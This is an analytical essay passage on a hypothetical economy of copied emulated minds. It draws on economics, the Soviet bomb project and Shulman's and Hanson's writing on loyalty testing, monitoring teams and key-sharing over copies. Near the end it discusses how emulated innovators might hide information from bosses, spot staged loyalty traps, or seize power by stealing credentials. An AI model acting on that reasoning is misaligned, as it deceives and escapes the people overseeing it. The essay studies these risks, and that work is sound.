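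### Leaving after a disagreement

Innovators also leave for reasons other than money. Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson, in *Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs* (2010), argued that many new firms begin when people inside an existing one disagree about what it should do next. Dissenters who can't persuade their colleagues leave to try the idea themselves if they are confident enough in it. This helps explain why successful firms, which have plenty of capable people with ideas of their own, produce so many spin-offs.

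In 1957, eight researchers left the semiconductor company run by William Shockley, who had explained why a few researchers produce so much more than others. They disliked how he ran it, and several disagreed with his decision to pursue a new kind of diode instead of silicon transistors. Shockley's company never became profitable. The eight founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a camera and instrument maker. Within two years, Jean Hoerni had invented the planar process for making transistors there, and Robert Noyce had used it to design a practical integrated circuit.

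Fairchild later lost people in the same way. In 1961 some of its engineers left to found Signetics because they wanted to concentrate on integrated circuits, which they thought got too little attention at Fairchild. Noyce and another of the original eight, Gordon Moore, left in 1968 to found Intel. Fairchild had trouble keeping its free minority, but the industry around it produced one important product after another.

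If Shockley had been able to copy his staff, he could have kept copies of the eight who left, but the copies would also have thought he was wrong about the diode. He could have restarted them from states saved before the argument, but they would probably have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. He could have avoided the argument by choosing more deferential people, but they might not have invented the planar process for him either.

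An employer who can prevent copies from leaving will find it easier to maintain a split. The economy may lose, however, because spin-offs give rejected ideas a second chance. Suppose a firm turns down ten proposals a year, one of which would have been a breakthrough. If the inventor can't take it elsewhere, the breakthrough is delayed until someone else has the idea or the managers change their minds. A firm could reduce the loss by licensing the idea and a copy of its inventor to anyone willing to fund them, though it may not want to create a competitor.

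### Difficult colleagues and resentful ones

A split workforce can also break down from inside. In *Toxic Workers* (2015), Michael Housman and Dylan Minor tried to measure the cost of bad colleagues, using records on more than 50,000 people at 11 companies. They called a worker toxic if the company had dismissed them for something like harassment, fraud or violence. They estimated that avoiding one toxic worker saved about 12,500 dollars, while hiring someone in the top 1 per cent for productivity gained about 5,300. Toxic workers also got more done than average, which may be why companies put up with them.

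These were mostly front-line service workers, whose output can't vary as much as researchers' can. If a top innovator is worth twelve average people, an employer can put up with a good deal of bad behaviour from that person. Someone who argues about research plans also isn't toxic in this sense. The figures are a better guide to the majority's jobs, where they support choosing docile workers, than to the innovators' jobs.

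Resentment may be harder to avoid, since it can arise even when nobody behaves badly. In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani put Indian factory workers into small groups and paid some groups equally and others unequally. Workers who earned less than their colleagues produced less and came to work less often, unless they could easily see that the better-paid colleagues produced more.

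Free innovators would be especially easy for other workers to resent. They may go years without producing anything a clerk would recognise as work, while enjoying freedom the clerk doesn't have. Workers chosen for docility might resent this less, or they might resent it just as much and not complain. An employer could keep the two groups apart, but the innovators would then see less of the work they are supposed to improve.

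Open dissent can spread quickly too. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. In another version, with 40 new people, two of Milgram's assistants posed as participants and refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 continued to the highest level. Seeing someone refuse probably showed people who were already uncomfortable that they could refuse too. A free innovator who tells the boss that a plan is stupid and isn't punished sets the same kind of example.

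Copying makes disobedience more all-or-nothing. In a human workforce, an argument for disobedience persuades some people and not others. If 10,000 clerks are recent copies of one person, an argument that works on one will probably work on most of them. The employer can test the argument on one copy first, and can restart the others from a state saved before they heard it. Restarting would also remove resentment, because an assistant who begins each day from the same saved state can't remember that the innovator she works for insulted her yesterday.

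An employer could keep an emulated research assistant patient by restarting her every morning, but she would forget the previous day's experiment. That would make her less useful, because a research assistant needs to learn how a project has gone. Restarting the innovators would likewise stop them from becoming more rebellious or more timid, but they would lose whatever they had been working towards unless they had written it down.

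### When the templates get old

Even if a firm keeps its free minority for centuries, the minority may stop making breakthroughs. A copy that runs continuously gains experience, but Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with subjective age, as human minds do. A copy restarted from the original scan is young again but knows nothing discovered in its field since the scan.

Suppose a mind stays inventive for 40 years of experience after its scan, and that catching up takes one year of study for every five years the field has advanced. A century after the scan, a fresh copy needs 20 years of study and has 20 inventive years left. If the trained copy is then duplicated, only one copy has to study, but every duplicate is 20 years older. After two centuries, catching up would take all 40 inventive years.

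As an illustration, a field made up of emulations that advanced at a thousand times today's speed would cover 200 years' worth of progress in about ten weeks. Fields that depend on slow experiments would take much longer. Employers could look for new templates, but a human child takes about 20 years to grow up. Unless employers scanned children and let the emulations grow up at high speed, a fast-moving field would have to rely on minds formed before the field began.

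Innovators may seem to decline with age partly because their topics run out. Tripodi and colleagues found that, after tenure, the researchers they followed had more hits with new topics than with topics they had already been working on. The comparison covers only people who managed to start a new topic, and they may have been unusually able. But if old topics do run out, an employer would do better to move an older copy of an innovator to a new problem than to restart her from the year of her great success, because the younger copy would want to work on the exhausted problem.

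Even so, the firm might keep the split. It could go on running the same celebrated templates, paying for their freedom and counting their patents, which might even increase as the templates got better at producing them. The firm would learn that they had stopped making breakthroughs only if a rival with different people made one.

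## Who would control the independent minority

An employer who keeps free innovators has to decide which freedoms they get. Control over them includes at least the powers to choose the problem, choose the method, decide what happens to the results, and start, pause or delete copies. Nobody has the last of these powers over human researchers, but it may matter most for emulations, because whoever can delete a copy and restart an earlier version can undo any decision the copy has made.

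The employer, the clan, the state or the innovators themselves could hold each of these powers. An employer pays for the hardware, so it has reason to look for problems whose solutions will sell, but it may suppress a discovery that would make its existing products obsolete. A clan would probably protect a mistreated copy better than an employer would, since the other copies can easily imagine themselves in its place, but it might delete an unsuccessful copy that wanted to go on working. A state can fund research that no firm would profit from and can make firms keep their promises, but its own promises are hard to enforce because it commands the army and the police. The innovators usually know most about which problems are ready to be solved, but they are also the most likely to spend ten years on a problem nobody else cares about.

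### Who decides in practice

The right to decide is often not enough to control a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because picking blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she has the right to overrule him.

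Let *B* be the profit from the boss's favourite project, and α the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If she finds out with probability *E* and he finds out with probability *e*, her expected profit, before the cost of her own time, is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The subordinate's effort determines *e*, and he makes less effort when *E* is high, because his work is wasted whenever the boss chooses for herself. Suppose that *B* is 100, α is 0.7, and *e* is 0.8 times the chance that the boss stays uninformed. A boss who never investigates expects 56. A boss who learns enough to choose for herself 20 per cent of the time also expects about 56, so she gains nothing by investigating. She would have expected 65 if the subordinate had kept up his effort. A boss who learns enough half the time expects 64.

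In this example, a little interference is worse than none, but a boss who knows the subject well should interfere a lot. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect bosses to keep decisions in the areas they know best from experience and to delegate innovative changes more than imitative ones, though they describe the evidence on innovation as weak. An employer can often judge a new way to check invoices but rarely a new idea in chemistry, so it would do better not to interfere with the chemist's work.

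Differences in speed would further reduce human owners' real authority. Peter McCluskey, commenting on one of Caplan's Econlib posts, pointed out that an owner who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day would see them only every three or four years of their own time. The top managers might do millennia of work between checks. The owner could hire emulated supervisors who run as fast as the innovators, but compliant supervisors who understood the research less well would have the same trouble as the owner, and those who understood it equally well would have real authority of their own.

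A subordinate may also keep the boss uninformed on purpose. Suppose an innovator has an 80 per cent chance of identifying his favourite project and would get half as much satisfaction from the boss's favourite. If he shares what he already knows, she is more likely to choose the project herself, which leaves him worse off on average. An innovator with the final say has no such reason for secrecy, because the boss can't overrule him and her suggestions help whenever he finds nothing himself. An employer of emulations could overcome some of this secrecy by starting extra copies of the innovator and questioning each in a different way, but somebody would have to know what to ask.

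Aghion and Tirole add that delegation can save on pay, as freedom to publish did with Stern's biologists. An employer whose copies can't refuse the job doesn't need to attract them this way, so it would delegate only to get better work out of them. It would have little reason to give innovators any say over whether their copies continue to run.

### Four arrangements

Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and describes four ways of dividing them. He matches full control to simple jobs and mixed control to complex ones. The other two arrangements are debt and ransom. Under debt, the worker owes a fixed sum or a percentage of income but is otherwise mostly free to choose a job and a place to live. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates, and a new lender who is better at motivating the worker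 often ends up holding the worker's debt.

| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Who gets the income | Use of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner, in detail | The owner | Often threatened and used |
| Mixed control | The owner sets the task and the worker settles many details | The owner, with a share for the worker | Rare |
| Debt | The worker | The worker, after repayments | Only in rare cases |
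| Ransom | The worker, subject to any new debt | The worker and whoever helped to pay | Depends on the new terms |

Hanson thinks debt should be good enough for most jobs in an emulation economy. He observes that slavery harms motivation, and that owners used mixed control more often when slaves had good opportunities for sabotage or escape. An innovator has an unusually good opportunity for sabotage, because if she fails to have an idea, nobody can prove she did so on purpose.

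A fixed debt suits a lawyer with regular fees much better than an inventor with one success in fifty years. Suppose each innovator copy borrows 1 unit for a year's hardware and has a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough worth 100. On average the copy earns twice what it borrowed, but a copy that borrowed alone would default 98 per cent of the time. A clan of 300 such copies that borrowed together would need three breakthroughs to repay the loan, and would have about a 94 per cent chance of getting them if the copies' chances were independent. A clan can therefore finance its own innovators and let them choose their problems, but only if it is large and its copies don't all have the same idea. An investor who took a percentage of each breakthrough instead of a fixed repayment could fund a smaller group.

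None of the four arrangements specifies who may start or delete copies, because human slaves and debtors could not be copied. This omission matters most for debt. A human debtor who defaults usually keeps their life and most of their freedom, but a lender who could delete a defaulting emulation, or restart it from a state saved before it learned to dispute the terms, would have almost full control over a nominally free worker.

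### Fear and the Soviet bomb

Hanson told Caplan that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan replied on Econlib that researchers have mostly studied people who are free to quit, and cited the speed of the Soviet bomb project as a counterexample.

The scientists worked in fear. Stalin put the project under Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of the secret police, and the Nuclear Museum's profile of Beria describes an atmosphere of terror and total secrecy. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Beria kept a representative in each nuclear plant to watch the staff. Scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, then used the same list for honours when it succeeded, so that those marked for execution became Heroes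 of Socialist Labour. Holloway doubts the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

The speed of the project is much weaker evidence for Caplan. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when Soviet scientists would have finished without intelligence from spies. They tested the bomb in August 1949, so spying may have saved two or three years. Even with that help, the project missed the original 1947 target of its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, and Beria had to tell Stalin that it would be late.

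Supplies also explain some of the timing, because frightened physicists could not have finished as fast without uranium ore. Kurchatov was already pleading with Beria for more support in 1944, and in August 1945 the government didn't know where it would find enough uranium. According to Holloway, official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Soviet physicists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the first reactor.

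Stalin used rewards as well as fear. Kurchatov (1946) wrote in his notes on a meeting with Stalin that Stalin wanted several thousand people to live "better than very well", with cars and country houses. In the same meeting someone questioned whether certain scientists were working for their country. Carnegie Quarterly reports that labour-camp prisoners did much of the manual work, while the scientists believed that the country needed a bomb and welcomed the chance to prove themselves. The government used something close to full control for digging and building, and mixed control for physics, as Hanson would expect. This doesn't prove that the physics required mixed control, since Stalin never tried the project without the privileges.

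Scientists had more room to refuse than Caplan suggests. Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project a couple of times before he joined the work on a hydrogen bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa, an eminent physicist, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. Kapitsa lost his positions but kept his life and freedom. When a party group attacked the physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, the head of the weapons laboratory told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone. Useful scientists had some protection, but they knew it would last only as long as Beria found them useful.

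Beria also faced the problem of real authority. Holloway describes him asking, on a visit to the plutonium plant, how he could know that the metal in front of him was plutonium. A physicist told him to feel that it was warm. Beria replied that someone could have heated it, and the physicist invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled. Beria walked off with no way of checking the answer, although he had the power to have the physicist shot.

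Lev Landau, one of the best theoretical physicists of the twentieth century, shows how an employer could lose a worker's initiative without noticing. The secret police had imprisoned him for a year in the late 1930s. The KGB's secret report *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957) acknowledges that he did his assigned tasks in good faith, but also says that in 1952 he was determined to do as little as possible of his important weapons work. He called himself an "educated slave" and told a friend that he did secret work only because it protected him as a Jew. In 1955 he persuaded a minister to excuse him from it. By the report's account, the state got competent calculations from him but no initiative. The report relies on informers and hidden microphones, however, and people sometimes exaggerate to friends how little work they do.

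Caplan's answer is that an owner could test copies of a worker to learn what the worker can do. On Econlib, he suggests giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threatening all the others with pain unless they perform as well. Stalin had no copies of Landau to test in this way. The method would work for calculations, where a few dozen copies are enough to show what a person can do, but it works badly for breakthroughs. Suppose an innovator who tries hard has a 4 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year, and one who barely tries has a 2 per cent chance. An employer who deletes everyone without a breakthrough after ten years would delete 82 per cent of those who barely try and 66 per cent of those who try hard. The employer would lose most of the hard workers while giving people only a modest reason to try harder.

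Fear also gives people a reason to choose whatever is most likely to work. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to be quick. Choosing the option most likely to work was sensible for a bomb, but it would be a poor habit in researchers whom an employer keeps for their originality.

The hydrogen bomb is better evidence for Caplan, because Soviet scientists did more of that work themselves. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study it, and only the one under Yakov Zeldovich received Fuchs's information about American ideas. Sakharov, who was in the other group, under Igor Tamm, came up with the "layer cake", in which layers of ordinary bomb material alternate with thermonuclear fuel. It exploded in August 1953 with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT. He did the main work on it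 while Stalin and Beria were in charge, so fear evidently didn't make originality impossible. But the scientists remained productive without either man, developing the more powerful two-stage design in 1954 and 1955, after Stalin had died and his successors had executed Beria.

The secret police also ran design bureaus staffed by imprisoned engineers, known as *sharashkas*. Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet aircraft designer, was under arrest when he and a team of fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2 bomber. It first flew in January 1941, and the government released him that summer. Sergei Korolev, a prisoner in the same bureau, was later freed and led the team that launched Sputnik. These bureaus are a problem for Hanson, because designing a bomber is neither routine nor physical. But the government knew what it wanted the aircraft to do and could soon find out whether it worked. The prisoners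 could also hope for release if they succeeded and had reason to fear a return to the ordinary camps. An owner who never intends to free its copies can't honestly offer them the same reward.

Talented people thus seem to be coercible into difficult work when someone else can specify the goal and check the result. Employers want free innovators mainly for work where nobody can do either.

### Keeping loyalties fixed

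Employers might not need to frighten innovators if they could keep them loyal. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that emulation makes this possible. An employer or a clan would start copies from a saved state, put them through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. If the copies proved loyal, every later copy started from that state would begin with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so each copy would work only for a limited time before a fresh one replaced it.

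Shulman expected the most successful groups to become what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. He thought some people already had suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds that view might mind deletion no more than forgetting an evening. A superorganism could then delete failed experiments and keep its members from selling copies of themselves without much help from the courts, and so earn enough from its improvements to pay for more research.

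A short life suits an invoice clerk, but a researcher may take years to understand a problem. Suppose that an employer replaces a researcher every year with a fresh copy from the original state, and that each new copy needs a month to study each year's worth of progress on the project. A copy that inherits six years' worth of progress spends six months studying it and six months adding to it. Each copy adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches twelve years' worth. After 20 copies, it is just under ten years' worth, about half of what a single researcher would have done in 20 years.

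For longer jobs, Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once the worker has learned what the job requires, and making short-lived copies from that. This preserves the learning, along with any change it has caused in the worker's loyalties. The employer therefore has to test every new snapshot, and return to an older one if the latest fails. If loyalty changed suddenly, frequent snapshots would limit the loss to a few weeks of work. But if it changed slowly over ten years, there might be no snapshot with both the knowledge and the old loyalty.

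Sakharov's career illustrates the difficulty. Holloway says that Soviet physicists showed little moral concern about the hydrogen bomb until the test of November 1955. Sakharov visited the site afterwards, saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out, and began to think about his responsibility. He campaigned against nuclear testing while continuing to design weapons, including the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1968 he published an essay abroad on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the government removed him from secret work. He became the country's best-known defender of human rights, and in 1980 the government sent him into internal exile.

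A copy of Sakharov saved in 1950 would have been loyal, but he would not have known how to build the bomb of 1955. He could have learned that from his later self's reports. The state would still have lost whatever he hadn't written down, and any new idea that depended on it. The copy might also have visited the next test site and reached the same conclusion as the original. The state could have tried to prevent that by keeping him away from the results of his work, but researchers usually need to see those.

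Staged tests would deter some disloyalty even if they failed to detect it. If a copy believes that 99 of every 100 chances to steal a secret are traps, it will seldom think the attempt worth the risk. But an employer can more easily stage a chance to steal a file than a decade in which a researcher gradually stops believing in the project. A brilliant researcher may also be better than most people at recognising a trap.

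Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a group restricted to brief copies of one version would innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. This objection is strong for research, because the yearly researcher above never finishes the project. It applies less to a superorganism that keeps a separate snapshot for each speciality, but that group must keep many versions loyal instead of one.

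Hanson also argued that making minds more loyal would probably harm something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. This argument is only suggestive, because evolution did not select for the mind most useful to an employer, and an employer choosing from all of humanity may find people who are both unusually loyal and unusually quick. Nobody has measured whether such people are less inventive.

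His main alternative was to rely on contracts, property rights and trade. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its running costs. People who can accept such terms should be easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism. Groups could then work together without sharing all their values, as firms do now. But a copy that has changed its mind after ten years of research may not feel bound by the agreement made before it was copied. Someone has to enforce the contract, both against such a copy and against an employer who breaks it.

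### A check on power or a ruling faction

The enforcers may themselves be copies. Shulman pointed out that a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a few tested emulations, enough to assign an observer to each of the other residents. It could replace each copy before its views changed. He thought such a force might uphold a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but might equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

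If most workers are compliant, the outcome depends on who gives the orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 officers to cooperate, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they are different people who decide independently, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If they are recent copies of one officer in the same situation, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal stays near 1 per cent. A government would presumably choose an officer who was even less likely to refuse.

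In that case, the free innovators might be the only people left who would say no. They would understand what new weapons or surveillance methods could do, and the government would find them hard to replace. Sakharov had both advantages, and his many honours, Holloway thinks, gave him some protection.

However, an innovator's refusal is easier to get round than a soldier's. A few people in the right positions may be able to stop an attack by refusing, but an invention is stopped only if everyone who could make it refuses. If five innovators could design a weapon and each independently has an even chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. The employer can also try again with a copy from before the refusal, or describe the project differently. Once the design exists, a compliant workforce can build the weapon without any of the innovators. Sakharov could not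 take back the bombs he had designed. His dissent mattered because he could publish abroad, and because other people were free enough to read him and argue with their governments.

The innovators might also try to take over. They would know more than their employer about the technology it depended on, perhaps including the software that runs and tests everyone else. If they came from a few clans, they could probably trust each other more than human plotters can. Someone who plans a coup today has to win over many officers, any of whom may refuse or inform on him. If the compliant majority obeys whoever holds the right credentials, the innovators might only need to steal them.

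In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a similar fear in dictators, asking why they often prefer loyal advisers to competent ones. In their model, a competent adviser is better at judging which plots will succeed, and so knows when betrayal is safe. An incompetent adviser can't tell a strong plot from a weak one and stays loyal out of caution. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes the paper as the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence.

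Suppose that 30 per cent of plots are strong enough to succeed if the adviser joins, that he gains 100 from joining a strong one, and that he loses 100 from joining a weak one. An adviser who can't tell them apart expects to lose 40 by joining and stays loyal. One who judges plots correctly with probability *q* should join those that look strong if

$$0.3q > 0.7(1-q)$$

This is true when *q* is above 0.7, so an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time endangers the ruler, but one who is right 60 per cent of the time does not. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, instead ties the trade-off to subordinates' prospects elsewhere. A capable official has better prospects under the next ruler and so has less reason to keep the present one in power.

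In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. Bad decisions follow because the people who know better can't stop them. An employer who had tortured or deleted large numbers of copies might likewise have much to fear from able copies. If it replaced its best innovators with safe ones to protect itself, it would give up the main benefit of a split workforce.

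Some facts make a takeover by innovators less likely than these models imply. The models concern officials close to power, and a chemist who wants to be left alone to work may not want to govern. Soviet physicists wrote letters to Stalin and avoided work they disliked, but they did not try to replace him. People who stage coups usually already command soldiers or police. Similarly, the greatest threat in a split workforce may come from whoever directs the compliant copies, and that person need not be an innovator. Gehlbach and his coauthors are working on a model in which the subordinate can attempt a coup to become the ruler, which fits such a director better than it fits a researcher.

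An employer could reduce the danger by choosing docile innovators, who seem to exist in reasonable numbers if docility and creativity are only weakly related. But innovators too docile to plot against their employer might also never refuse a monstrous order, so the safest arrangement for the employer would leave the fewest people able to restrain it.

### Dividing the powers

No single party needs to hold all four powers. The innovators could choose the methods and most of the problems, while the employer could set the budget and own the results. The employer could also end its funding for a project, but the clan would keep the saved states, so the employer could not secretly restart a researcher from a state saved before a disagreement.

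Aghion and Tirole's model gives an economic reason for this kind of division. If several owners must agree before overruling a subordinate, they will overrule the subordinate less often, and the subordinate will show more initiative. Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate can start a project without permission and the boss can stop it only at a high cost. If stopping the project costs 50, a boss who would gain 20 by stopping it lets it continue, and one who would gain 200 stops it. An emulation employer can pause a copy at almost no cost, so it would have to create the cost deliberately, for instance by promising the clan compensation, a promise that is worth something only if a court will enforce it.

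The same principle could protect the copies themselves. Suppose that the employer, the clan and a court each hold one key, and that restarting or deleting an innovator takes two of the three. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse, at least two will agree about 3 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a proper request, about 97 per cent of proper requests will go through. Requiring all three keys would cut the chance of an abuse to one in a thousand but block more than a quarter of proper requests. These figures all assume that the holders decide independently. If the court's staff are obedient copies who take orders from a government that owns the employer, that government in practice controls two keys, which is enough under the two-key rule.

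Shulman proposed that rival groups monitor each other through joint teams, made up of copies from each group, that would inspect everyone for breaches of a treaty. Every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public to prevent secret codes, and the groups could regularly return the teams to saved states so that they did not carry secrets away. He had states or superorganisms in mind, but employers and clans could use similar teams to check that nobody was running stolen or unauthorised copies. The teams could count copies and inspect logs, but they would be much less able to judge whether an employer had cancelled a research project for a good reason.

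Law could help innovators most before the scan. Hanson expects the first emulations to come from well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. A top innovator could refuse to be scanned unless a trust held the saved states and the contract limited what employers could do with them. Innovators would have much less bargaining power afterwards, when the employer has the file and the original person may be dead. If Caplan is right that the law would not treat emulations as human, the copies could not enforce the contract themselves, so an innovator would have to rely on human heirs or a human organisation.

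Even good laws need people who will apply them against the powerful. If a government allowed independence only in research, its courts and police would carry out an unlawful order even though its inventors could object. It would also need some independent people, from several clans, among its judges, its officers and those who control the saved states. They would cost more than compliant ones and would sometimes obstruct lawful orders, so any government that wanted quick obedience would be tempted to replace them.
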